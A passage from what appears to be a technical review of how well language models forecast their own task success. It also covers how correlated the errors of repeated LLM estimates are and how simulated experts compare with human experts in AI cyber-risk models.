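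Suvarna and colleagues computed error bars with a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks 1,000 times, so that attempts at the same task did not count as independent. The Brier scores imply that the standard error of the overconfidence on TBLite is at most about 5 points. All three models were clearly overconfident there, but the increase of 2 or 3 points on the harder benchmark could easily be due to chance.

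The size of the gap also depends on the scaffold, which the prompt did not describe. In a smaller test on TBLite with three attempts per task, GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 73% to 84% across four scaffolds. A prediction of 86% would be 13 points too high with the worst scaffold and 2 points too high with the best.

### What averaging discards

The scores use only the mean of a model's repeated estimates, so five estimates of 50% score the same as estimates of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The scores therefore don't show whether a model made larger errors on tasks where its estimates varied more. Checking this would directly test whether the spread of repeated estimates is informative about uncertainty.

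The five estimates are also repeats within a single run, so averaging them reduces only the sampling noise.

### Forecasts and decisions

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also collected one estimate and one attempt per task, but used many more tasks. Their first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the problem first and base its estimate on the result.

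Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate. Overestimation fell steadily from the least to the most capable Claude model, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the models separated solvable from unsolvable tasks. This is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Most models did better than chance. The AUROC rose with capability only among the Claude models, most of which still scored below several Llama and GPT models. Lowering every estimate by 20 points would change a model's overconfidence but not its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates.

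The second experiment tested whether experience helps models forecast their own success. A model received nine contracts in turn, each for one Python problem, and stated its chance of success before accepting or declining. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context, and the prompt included a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. Half of the problems had been solved by every model, and the other half by none. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

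Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline some contracts. By the fifth, it accepted about half of the offers and its profits had risen, although its stated probabilities of success had fallen much less than its acceptance rate and its AUROC had not improved. Profits also rose considerably for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

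The decisions were mostly consistent with the estimates. Nearly all of a model's choices fitted a simple rule of accepting when the stated probability exceeded some threshold p. At the threshold, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its profit so far and u(w) is the value it places on that profit. If every dollar is worth the same, p is 50%. Barkan and colleagues inferred higher thresholds and concluded that the models were averse to risk. A threshold of 80%, for example, means that losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. However, a model that treated its own "80%" as an inflated number would behave in the same way, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

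### Estimates during longer tasks

Working on a task did not consistently help models judge their chances of success in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment. Ten models worked on 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chances after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and GPT-4o was the only model that became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures after finishing than after their first tool call. The reasoning models were no better than the others.

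In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent forecast the success of another agent running on the same model. Before the work began, the forecasting agent could read the code but not run or change it. They tested this on 100 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | Success rate | Predicted before the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
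|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't improve the agents' ability to tell successes from failures, and may have worsened it. The differences for individual models are not significant, because each model had at most 35 successes. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task.

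The average estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through an attempt to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. Barkan and colleagues found the reverse pattern for the Sonnet models. The estimates fell for successful and failed attempts alike, so the drop did little to show which attempts would fail. The results may differ because of the models and tasks, or because it matters whether an agent assesses its own work in progress or another agent's.

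### Calibrating to expected accuracy

Yang, Wu and colleagues compare each estimate with the model's expected accuracy on that question, measured from 100 sampled answers to avoid the noise of single attempts. They call this capability calibration. Sampling error adds a negligible 0.0025 at most to the average squared error.

They compared several ways of producing the estimate for three models on seven sets of questions:

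- The model states a probability that it can answer the question.
- The model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer correctly, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the estimate.
- A probe, trained on questions with measured success rates, makes the estimate before the model answers.
- The model answers several times, and the share of answers that agree with the most common one is the estimate.

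The last method takes more computation than answering the question, which makes it impractical for deciding how much computation to use. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the stated probabilities and the probe for two of the models. The "50%" columns show the error from always answering 50%, derived from the published error of random guesses.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, stated | Probe | 50% | gpt-oss-20b, stated | Probe | 50% |
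|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 50 | 34 | 45 | 35 | 32 | 42 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 68 | 17 | 48 | 43 | 16 | 47 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 21 | 19 | 48 | 16 | 17 | 49 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 31 | 22 | 44 | 14 | 15 | 47 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 64 | 24 | 44 | 24 | 31 | 39 |
| MMLU (mixed exams) | 36 | 31 | 45 | 28 | 30 | 47 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 52 | 40 | 36 | 33 | 38 | 39 |

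Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities were worse than a constant 50% on four of the seven sets, including the hardest set in each subject. gpt-oss-20b's were better than the constant on all seven sets and better than the probe on five. The third model, Olmo-3-7B, performed similarly to Qwen3-8B. How useful stated probabilities are therefore depends heavily on the model, and an evaluator would have to test each model's probabilities before trusting them. The probe avoided the largest errors, but it needs access to the model's internals and a training set of measured success rates.

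Yang, Wu and colleagues used imperfect estimates of success to divide a fixed number of attempts among MATH-500 questions, giving more attempts to questions where another try was more likely to help. gpt-oss-20b solved more questions when the division was based on either the stated probabilities or the probe than when it was equal.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes rewarding a model when the probability of success it states before answering matches its accuracy over repeated samples. But this training may change the success rate the model is learning to predict.

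In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. The right decision was to attempt a maths question if at least one of five sampled answers was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. Training the models simply to output the right decision reduced their problem-solving performance, on average, to about a third of its original level in maths and a fifth in science. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions preserved their performance.

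Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues then sampled new answers from the trained models and scored the models' decisions against those answers. They used macro F1, which gives equal weight to both kinds of decision and equals 1 if all are correct. In maths, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 before training and from 0.75 to 0.89 after reinforcement learning. The gains in science were smaller.

A model can attempt about the right share of questions and still choose poorly among them. One of the alternative training methods produced a model that chose to attempt 82.4% of maths questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt or skip a question were right. Attempting every question would have been right 81.8% of the time. The labels are also lenient, because they count a question as solvable if at least one of five answers is correct. A question with a true success rate of 20%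 has a 67% chance of meeting that standard.

### Rating skill by type of task

An evaluator might ask a model how good it is at a type of task, rather than asking about individual tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with predictions from 31 tables of data, such as whether a flight would be delayed. Each model read a description of the table and what it had to predict, then rated its confidence from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 1, or predicted its own score. The three smaller models' ratings were essentially unrelated to their performance, while GPT-4o's were of some use in predicting its performance.

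The spread of the model's predictions across the rows of a table was a better guide to its performance. For GPT-4o, this spread explained about 60% of the variation in performance between tables. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every row usually has little basis for telling the rows apart.

Ratings by subject may fail because performance varies a lot within a subject. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict different columns of the same tables, differences between tables explained only 19% of the variation in its performance. The evaluator should therefore describe the actual tasks to A rather than ask how good B is at "programming".

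*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of self-report from 12 models on 38 tasks. The models' self-ratings of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did, especially for open-source models and harder tasks.

### Overrating one's own answers

Models also tend to rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models an exam question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's. They tested all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong.

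When the models stated percentages, their confidence was 18 points higher on average for answers presented as their own than for identical answers not presented that way. The gap was 16 points when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal probabilities, and 27 when the models chose from labels such as "low" and "very high". The gap in stated percentages varied widely between models and was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B. Differences in answer quality can't explain the gap, since the answers were the same.

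Comparisons of different answers are harder to interpret. In a small test of 25 tasks by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's. But Gemini also rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own, and GPT had the higher success rate on the full set of tasks.

This bias concerns existing answers, so it doesn't directly explain overconfidence before an attempt. It could still affect a forecast if the model drafts a solution first. The prompt in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) tells the model not to solve the problem. The paper also asks two other models to forecast the success of gpt-oss-120b, just as the evaluator asks A about B. Each forecast is a single answer at temperature zero.

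### The centre without the quartiles

Most of these studies elicited a single probability, which can't show how uncertain a model is about its success rate. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a model solves a task half the time, another considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and a third thinks the model is equally likely to succeed always or never. All three should give a 50% chance of success on the next attempt, so even a perfect score on such forecasts wouldn't show whether a forecaster's quartiles for the success rate were right.

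The single probability also corresponds to the mean of the forecaster's distribution, not its median, so these tests don't fully check the middle number of a triple either.

Asking a second question, how likely two successes in a row are, could reveal the missing width. If attempts are independent given the true rate, this probability equals the squared mean of the forecaster's distribution plus its variance. The three forecasters above would answer 25%, 33% and 50%, and one whose quartiles for a task are 35%, 50% and 65% should answer about 30%. Small inconsistencies between the two answers would distort the estimated width, so asking for quartiles is probably safer.

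Suvarna and colleagues, and Yang, Wu and colleagues, already have the measured success rates needed to test quartile estimates and would only have to change the prompt. Where each task is attempted only once, as in the work of Barkan and colleagues, there is no way to tell whether a task's true rate falls inside a stated range. Even 32 attempts leave a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, and a model can fail all 32 at a task it occasionally solves. Qwen3.5-9B failed every attempt at 44% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. On those tasks, a stated range of 1 to 5% would count as a miss even if the true rate was within it.

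## Tests of whether repeated elicitations are independent

The more strongly the errors in the evaluator's twenty answers are correlated, the less information those answers add beyond a single one. Researchers have varied the random sampling, wording, persona, context and base model, and in most of these tests the errors stayed largely the same.

### Sampling randomness alone

The most direct measurements come from *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, in which Zou and Liu asked models for regression coefficients. A coefficient measures how much an outcome, such as a house's price, changes when one feature increases and the others stay the same. They used a fixed prompt to tell the model to answer as an expert statistician and give an estimate, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for every coefficient in a problem. The problems had 6 to 10 coefficients each and covered house prices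 in California and New York, diabetes, breast cancer, and an artificial "stress test" whose true coefficients were random numbers.

Claude Opus 4.7 answered each problem three times, except New York. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, answered all of them three times and was also used for the larger experiments. Zou and Liu correlated the errors in these answers rather than the answers themselves.

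| What differed between the answers | Problems | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone (Gemini) | 2 | 0.99 |
| Six wordings of the prompt (Gemini) | 2 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Twenty wordings written by a model (Gemini) | 3 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Claude or Gemini | 4 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| All recorded answers to the original prompt | 5 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The paper's abstract summarises these figures as 0.92 to 0.99, slightly narrower than the full results.

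At such correlations, averaging should barely reduce the error. Zou and Liu tested this with twenty answers from Gemini at a temperature of 0.7, measuring the distance between the averaged estimates and the true coefficients. Going from one answer to twenty changed the distance from 1.15 to 1.16 on the California problem and from 0.98 to 0.97 on the stress test, and left it at 0.72 on diabetes. If the errors had been independent and averaged zero, the distance would have shrunk by a factor of about 4.5, to roughly 0.26 on California. Changing the temperature to 0.2 or 1.0 changed the distance by at most 0.10.

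The logarithmic pool with unit weights multiplies the twenty distributions together, which made the ranges much worse. On diabetes, the pool's 90% ranges contained 76% of the true coefficients with one answer and 10% with twenty. On California, the share fell from 42% to zero.

Rounding seems to explain little of the agreement on California. Although 98% of the stated coefficients were multiples of 0.05, the correlation fell only from 0.990 to 0.989 when Zou and Liu added random noise to undo the rounding.

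### When repeated guesses help

By contrast, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing LLM World Models* that the median of 30 answers was usually more accurate than the single answer a model gave at temperature zero, often by a wide margin. They asked ten models from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how many marbles, sweets or coins fit in a container, how large some economic or social quantity would be in 2024, and what share of the vote Kamala Harris would win in each US state. Each model reasoned step by step and answered each question 30 times at a temperature of 1.

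When asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, Mixtral-8x7B gave 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384. Their median was 81, and the true number was 62. The error that varied between repeats was much larger than the error they shared, whereas Zou and Liu's data had hardly any error between repeats to remove.

The reported errors allow a rough check of this explanation. If combining n answers multiplies the squared error by q, the formula for the effective number of draws implies an error correlation of (nq − 1)/(n − 1). The table shows distances from the true coefficients for Zou and Liu, and average errors as a fraction of the true value for Chuang and colleagues.

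| Test | One answer | Combined | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, California coefficients | 1.15 | 1.16 | About 1 |
| Gemini, stress test | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4, containers | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4, election | 0.05 | 0.05 | About 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, election | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, election | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, containers | 16.82 | 0.64 | Below 0 |

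The conversion is approximate for the guessing tasks, because the single answers were generated at temperature zero and the combined ones are medians. Still, GPT-4 looks much like the models that stated coefficients, while weaker models benefited from repetition because their single answers were often far off. The gain in the last row is larger than averaging 30 independent errors could produce, since that would reduce the typical error by a factor of 5.5 at most. The median did better because absurd answers have little effect on it. The mean of GPT-3.5's 30 answers was far worse than its single answer, with an average error of 1,588 times the true value.

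Chuang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the spread of a model's answers and the benefit of taking the median, which seems to contradict this explanation. However, they measured the benefit relative to the most common of the 30 answers. Choosing the most common answer already combines the samples, so their analysis does not test whether spread predicts the median's gain over a single answer.

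Taking the median also did not remove the error that the repeated answers shared. In the mapped election forecasts, Llama 2 7B's medians gave Donald Trump 194 electoral votes and its temperature-zero answers gave him 176, but he won 312. GPT-4's answers about containers were more consistent than those of most other models, but their median was still off by 100% on average, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 70B.

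The evaluator's own case resembles GPT-4's, because her twenty medians hardly differ.

Zou and Liu studied regression coefficients, so we can only infer that her answers also share most of their error. The correlation may be lower for success rates if A sees good evidence. If the repeat error stayed at 2.2 points while measured results for similar models reduced the shared error from 10 points to 4, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to 0.77. Averaging would then reduce the typical error by a larger fraction, from 4.6 points to about 4.

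### Wording

Rewording the question is an easy way to start a new run, but it may not provide a fresh opinion. In Zou and Liu's largest test, a model wrote twenty versions of the prompt and Gemini answered each one three times. The average of all 60 answers was further from the truth than the average for the original prompt on California (1.29 instead of 1.10) and New York (0.53 instead of 0.46), but slightly closer on diabetes (0.70 instead of 0.76).

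Individual wordings did matter. On New York, the distance ranged from 0.45 for the best version to 1.22 for the worst.

Much of the shared error arose because the models' answers followed the simple association between each feature and the outcome, rather than the coefficient they were asked for. For example, houses with an extra bathroom sell for much more partly because they tend to be larger, but the coefficient should describe the effect of a bathroom in houses of equal size. For Gemini, this substitution accounted for 97% of the squared error on California.

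Zou and Liu tried to correct it by listing the correlations between all the features and asking explicitly for effects with the other features held fixed. On the real California data, the substitution still accounted for 96% of the squared error, down from 98%.

A similar problem could arise if A consistently estimates B's success rate on a typical task instead of the share of all attempts that succeed, or assumes a larger token budget than B has. If the evaluator used twenty wordings that all omitted the budget, the estimates would share the budget error. A wording that states the budget might remove the error, though the failed correction above shows that a clear instruction is not always enough.

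### Persona

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, influenced cybersecurity estimates. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same base model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while estimates from the same persona on different base models differed by 4.8. If both figures reflect normal variation, changing the base model produced about four times as much variance as changing the persona.

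Another test replaced the panel's five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", personas told to reason carefully about probabilities. On another set of questions, this changed the panel's average estimate by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

The quantities had no known true values, so these comparisons measure how much the answers differ and cannot show whether their errors are correlated. They show that personas produce some variety, but not whether that variety brings the average closer to the truth. Part of any difference between personas is also sampling noise, and the only way to separate it out is to ask each persona several times.

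After the panellists read a mediator's summary of the first round, the difference between personas fell from 2.4 points to 0.5, while the difference between base models hardly changed, from 4.8 points to 4.4. One panel's second-round answers are therefore nearly copies of a single estimate. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models as better signals of uncertainty than the final spread. Evaluators who want to estimate error components should also record the answers before any discussion.

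### Shared or fresh context

Answers within one context influence each other directly. When a model gives five estimates in one response, as in Jhang's work, a first estimate that is too high may make the others too high as well. The evaluator should count all the estimates in one response as one draw.

Fresh contexts prevent this influence, but the answers may then contradict each other. Suppose the evaluator splits her 100 tasks into an easy half and a hard half and asks about each half and the full set in three separate conversations. A's answers are 70% for the easy half, 35% for the hard half and 45% for the full set. These can't all be right, because the rate on the full set must be the average of the rates on the two halves, which would be 52.5%. In a single conversation, A's earlier answers would be in its context, so its third answer could be consistent with them. But if the answer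 for the easy half were 10 points too high, a consistent answer for the full set could be 5 points too high as a result.

Lorenz and Fritz describe this as a design choice between coherence across related estimates and independence from earlier answers, and do not report testing which setting is more accurate. Coherence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since answers of 90%, 70% and 80% would be consistent with each other even if B solved almost nothing.

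The evaluator can also ask separately and then adjust the answers to make them coherent. The smallest adjustment, measured by the sum of squared changes, turns 70, 35 and 45 into 67.5, 32.5 and 50. This treats all three answers as equally reliable, but she could give more weight to any she trusts more. The 7.5-point gap before the adjustment shows that at least one answer was substantially wrong.

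A researcher can get some consistency between related answers and some independence between runs by treating a whole conversation as one run. Questions whose answers must fit together belong in the same conversation, and each new run starts from an empty context. The three quantiles of an estimate belong together because, if she asked for them in separate calls, the stated 25th percentile could come out above the median.

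### Base model

Zou and Liu found highly correlated errors even between models from different companies, which seem the best source of independent errors. The correlations between Claude's and Gemini's errors were 0.99 on California, 0.93 on diabetes, 0.99 on breast cancer and 0.89 on the stress test. The last figure is based on only six coefficients, and its 95% interval runs from 0.77 to nearly 1. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, was considerably more accurate on California, but its errors there still had a correlation of 0.96 with those of each of the other two models.

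On California, the models' errors were correlated mostly because the models all reported simple associations. When Zou and Liu removed that component from the errors, the correlations between pairs of models fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. On the stress test, the correlations stayed at 0.96–0.99 after the same removal.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share a false belief. The stress test's true coefficients were random, so no model could have predicted them, and two models that always answered zero would have had perfectly correlated errors. Similarly, if B has an unannounced tool that raises its success rate by 15 points, every model without information about the tool will tend to underestimate that rate by the same amount.

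Of these three models, only Claude Opus 4.7 was a frontier model. Zou and Liu expect the errors of different frontier models to be correlated as well, but did not test this.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined more models and found more variety. He asked 15 models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, for the probability that each of 208 statements was true. The statements came from resolved questions on Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market. Each model gave one forecast per statement. The models' Brier scores averaged 0.342. Their mean forecast scored 0.266, slightly better than the best single model's 0.273.

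The mean forecast's squared error is lower than the average individual squared error by the variance of the forecasts around their mean. Here that variance is 0.076, a typical spread of 28 percentage points. Averaging 15 such forecasts removed 22% of the squared error, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.76. This correlation includes the effect of chance in the outcomes, which affects every forecast alike. The models disagreed enough for averaging to help, but most of their error was shared.

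Part of the models' apparent skill came from memory. Many of the statements had been resolved before their training data ended, so the data could have included the outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 70% of the statements resolved before its cutoff and 44% of those resolved later. Douven therefore assembled 94 statements resolved after every model's cutoff, 48 from the original set and 46 new. The Brier score of the five small models' mean forecast was 35.8% worse than that of the ten large commercial models on the full original set, but only 8.9% worse on these 94 statements.

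He also trained two methods to weight the models, using the 160 earlier statements, and tested them on the clean ones.

| Method | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 | Not given |
| Mean of the 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 |

On statements the models could not remember, the plain mean was worse than always answering 50% and did not separate true statements from false ones. The learned weights recovered some information, but only logistic regression beat the constant forecast, by a small margin. It was closer to the truth than the plain mean on 46 of the 94 statements, so its advantage depended on large gains on a few of them.

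Douven attributes the benefit to models whose errors differ from those of the others. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors and −0.08 with its accuracy rank. With 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. His simplest formula uses only the difference between the answers of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, and scored 0.243 on the clean statements. It can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so some of its success comes from avoiding confident mistakes. He also derived it using 48 of the 94 statements on which he scored it.

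Each model in Douven's data answered only once, so an evaluator can't use the data to separate differences between models from sampling noise. To decide whether to spend money on more models or on more answers per model, an evaluator needs repeated answers from each of several models.

### A layout for measuring the components

A suitable test would use questions with known answers, such as the measured success rates of 40 agents on a fixed benchmark. The results should have appeared after the training cutoffs of all the base models that make the estimates. For each agent, the evaluator would do the following:

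1. Choose three base models from different companies.
2. Start four runs on each, every one with an empty context and a wording and persona drawn at random from a prepared list.
3. Sample three repeats in each run by sending the identical prompt in separate calls, with caching off and different random seeds.
4. Ask for all three quartiles in every call, and record the answers without showing them to any other run.

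This gives 36 answers per agent and 1,440 in total. The stated median in repeat k of run j on base model m can then be written as

x(m, j, k) = θ + b + a(m) + u(m, j) + e(m, j, k).

This is the earlier model of errors with one addition, a(m), the error specific to a base model. The run error u(m, j) now covers only differences between runs on the same base model, such as wording and persona.

The evaluator calculates the first three quantities in the table for each agent, then averages each one over the 40 agents. The values are invented and are in squared percentage points.

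| Calculated from the answers | Value | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between repeats in a run | 6 | V_repeat |
| Variance between run averages on one base model | 14 | V_run + V_repeat/3 |
| Variance between base-model averages | 30 | V_model + V_run/4 + V_repeat/12 |
| Mean squared error of the overall average | 81.5 | V_shared + 30/3 + measurement error |

Working down the table gives V_repeat = 6, V_run = 14 − 2 = 12, and V_model = 30 − 3 − 0.5 = 26.5. If the measured success rates have a standard error of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example of a fixed benchmark, the measurement error variance is about 2.5 and V_shared is 81.5 − 10 − 2.5 = 69.

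A single answer has an expected squared error of 113.5. The correlation between errors is 0.95 for repeats within the same run, 0.84 for different runs on the same base model, and 0.61 for different base models. The evaluator can use these figures to compare elicitation designs before asking about a new agent.

| Design | Calls | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 10.7 |
| One run of 36 repeats | 36 | 10.4 |
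| 12 runs of 3 repeats on one base model | 36 | 9.8 |
| One answer from each of three base models | 3 | 9.2 |
| The full layout | 36 | 8.9 |

Three calls to different base models would work better than 36 calls to one, and the other 33 calls in the full layout would add little. If the correlation between base models were 0.95 instead, as in most of Zou and Liu's comparisons, even the full layout would barely improve on a single answer.

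Random wordings and personas keep the runs comparable but don't show which of the two matters more. To find out, a researcher could test every base model with all four combinations of two wordings and two personas. The researcher would then have to estimate the effects of wording and persona separately, because an error caused by one wording would recur across base models, and the simple formulas above would count part of it as shared.

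Forty agents are enough for a rough estimate of V_shared. With independent normal errors, the mean squared error of 81.5 would have a standard error of about 18, so V_shared could easily be 50 or 90. The estimate would be less precise if some of the agents were built on the same underlying model. The test observes a habit such as rating every agent too highly only once per base model, so the evaluator should also report each base model's average error over the 40 agents.

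## Comparison with human experts and use in risk models

An evaluator can measure shared error only on questions with known answers, and builders of risk models have few such questions. They instead compare simulated experts with human experts, then multiply many of the estimates together.

### The four-part question

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, explains its procedure for modeling risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and applies it to nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step of the attack.

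Experts estimate each factor for about five levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task that the AI system can reliably solve. For each factor at each level, they give four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Letting experts choose the confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

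The human experts first answered alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and answered again. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each attack type required 50 sets of estimates from every expert, so they covered only one type, a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI used simulated experts for the other eight attack types.

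Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five security specialists with different backgrounds. In each role, it analysed the benchmark task, set bounds, weighed the arguments, criticised its own estimate and then stated the final numbers. The prompt also told the model that it had been overconfident in the past. Each persona answered once, at a temperature of 1.0. SaferAI used a single round because a second round had not significantly changed the quality of the estimates.

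### From ranges to a distribution

SaferAI then fits a distribution to each expert's answers, using a Beta distribution for a probability and a PERT distribution for a count or an amount of money. A PERT distribution is a Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b, with a most likely value m and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. SaferAI treats the expert's best guess as the most likely value, since experts tend to report that rather than a mean or median.

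The fit uses each range at the expert's own confidence level, so ranges with different confidence levels don't need rescaling. Suppose two experts both guess 50% and state a range of 35% to 65%, but one is 90% confident in it and the other 50%. If both divide the remaining probability equally between the two ends, the first expert's endpoints are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the second's are the 25th and 75th, as in A's answer. Fitted Beta distributions give the following ranges.

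| Stated confidence in 35 to 65 | Implied 50% range | Implied 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 to 56 | 35 to 65 |
| 50% | 35 to 65 | 17 to 83 |

A simpler method would stretch the second expert's range in proportion to the confidence level, giving a 90% range of 23 to 77. The converted range therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and neither conversion corrects overconfidence.

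It may also be unclear what probability a simulated expert's range is meant to cover. In its general instructions, SaferAI tells the model to give a 90% interval whenever the prompt asks for a credible interval, but in the final question it asks for a minimum, a maximum and the model's confidence in that range.

The distributions are combined by Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs:

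1. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
2. Draw one value for every factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values to get one possible level of annual harm.
4. Repeat, and use all the results as the distribution of annual harm.

For any single factor, this produces an equally weighted mixture of the experts' distributions (a linear pool). Using the same expert throughout a draw preserves some dependence between factors, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them. Once the expert is chosen, however, the draws for different factors are independent. For the simulated experts, the methodology paper also describes taking a simple average of the five estimates, which would discard their disagreement.

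### Nine experts and five personas

For the ransomware model, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of counts and amounts were up to 70% lower. Because of these differences, the human experts sometimes predicted a total increase in harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

The close agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both groups saw the same estimate of each step's success probability without AI, and a probability can't exceed 100%. If that baseline is 70% and AI can only help, two experts who know nothing else might say 75% and 80%, which are about 6% apart in relative terms. Counts have no such ceiling, so estimating them tests more of an expert's own judgement.

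The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did. As the assumed AI capability rose, the human experts' distributions of total harm developed heavier tails, which makes sense for systems that nobody has yet observed. The simulated experts' uncertainty stayed at a similar level, though it was lowest for the AI systems of the time. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt said that it could solve all the easier ones too.

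Narrow ranges can lower the expected harm as well as the uncertainty. In two of the attack types that only simulated experts assessed, the risk model's estimate of harm was lower with current AI than without it. According to SaferAI, this happened because the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause some friction for skilled attackers, and because they often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100. The PERT mean is (5 + 40 + 100)/6, or about 24. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 20, the mean falls by nearly half, to about 13, even though the most likely value has risen.

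The human ranges are also an unreliable standard. SaferAI checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average. The rank correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently without the expert noticing.

SaferAI also had a human specialist check all the simulated estimates of AI's effect for implausible values. An earlier experiment suggests that such reviews can catch large errors. SaferAI falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, wrote matching rationales and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three false values. In one case SaferAI had changed 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%. The experiment did not test whether a reviewer would notice a range half as wide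 as it should be around a plausible best guess.

### Replicating three expert studies

Lorenz and Fritz, whose panels predicted agents' benchmark scores well, also used two rounds of simulated experts to repeat three human studies.

The first study, by Murray and colleagues, asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI systems of increasing capability. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8 points.

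The second study, by SaferAI, had nine experts. The simulated panels again followed the human medians well on probabilities and less well on counts. The table shows the final medians for the highest level of AI capability.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

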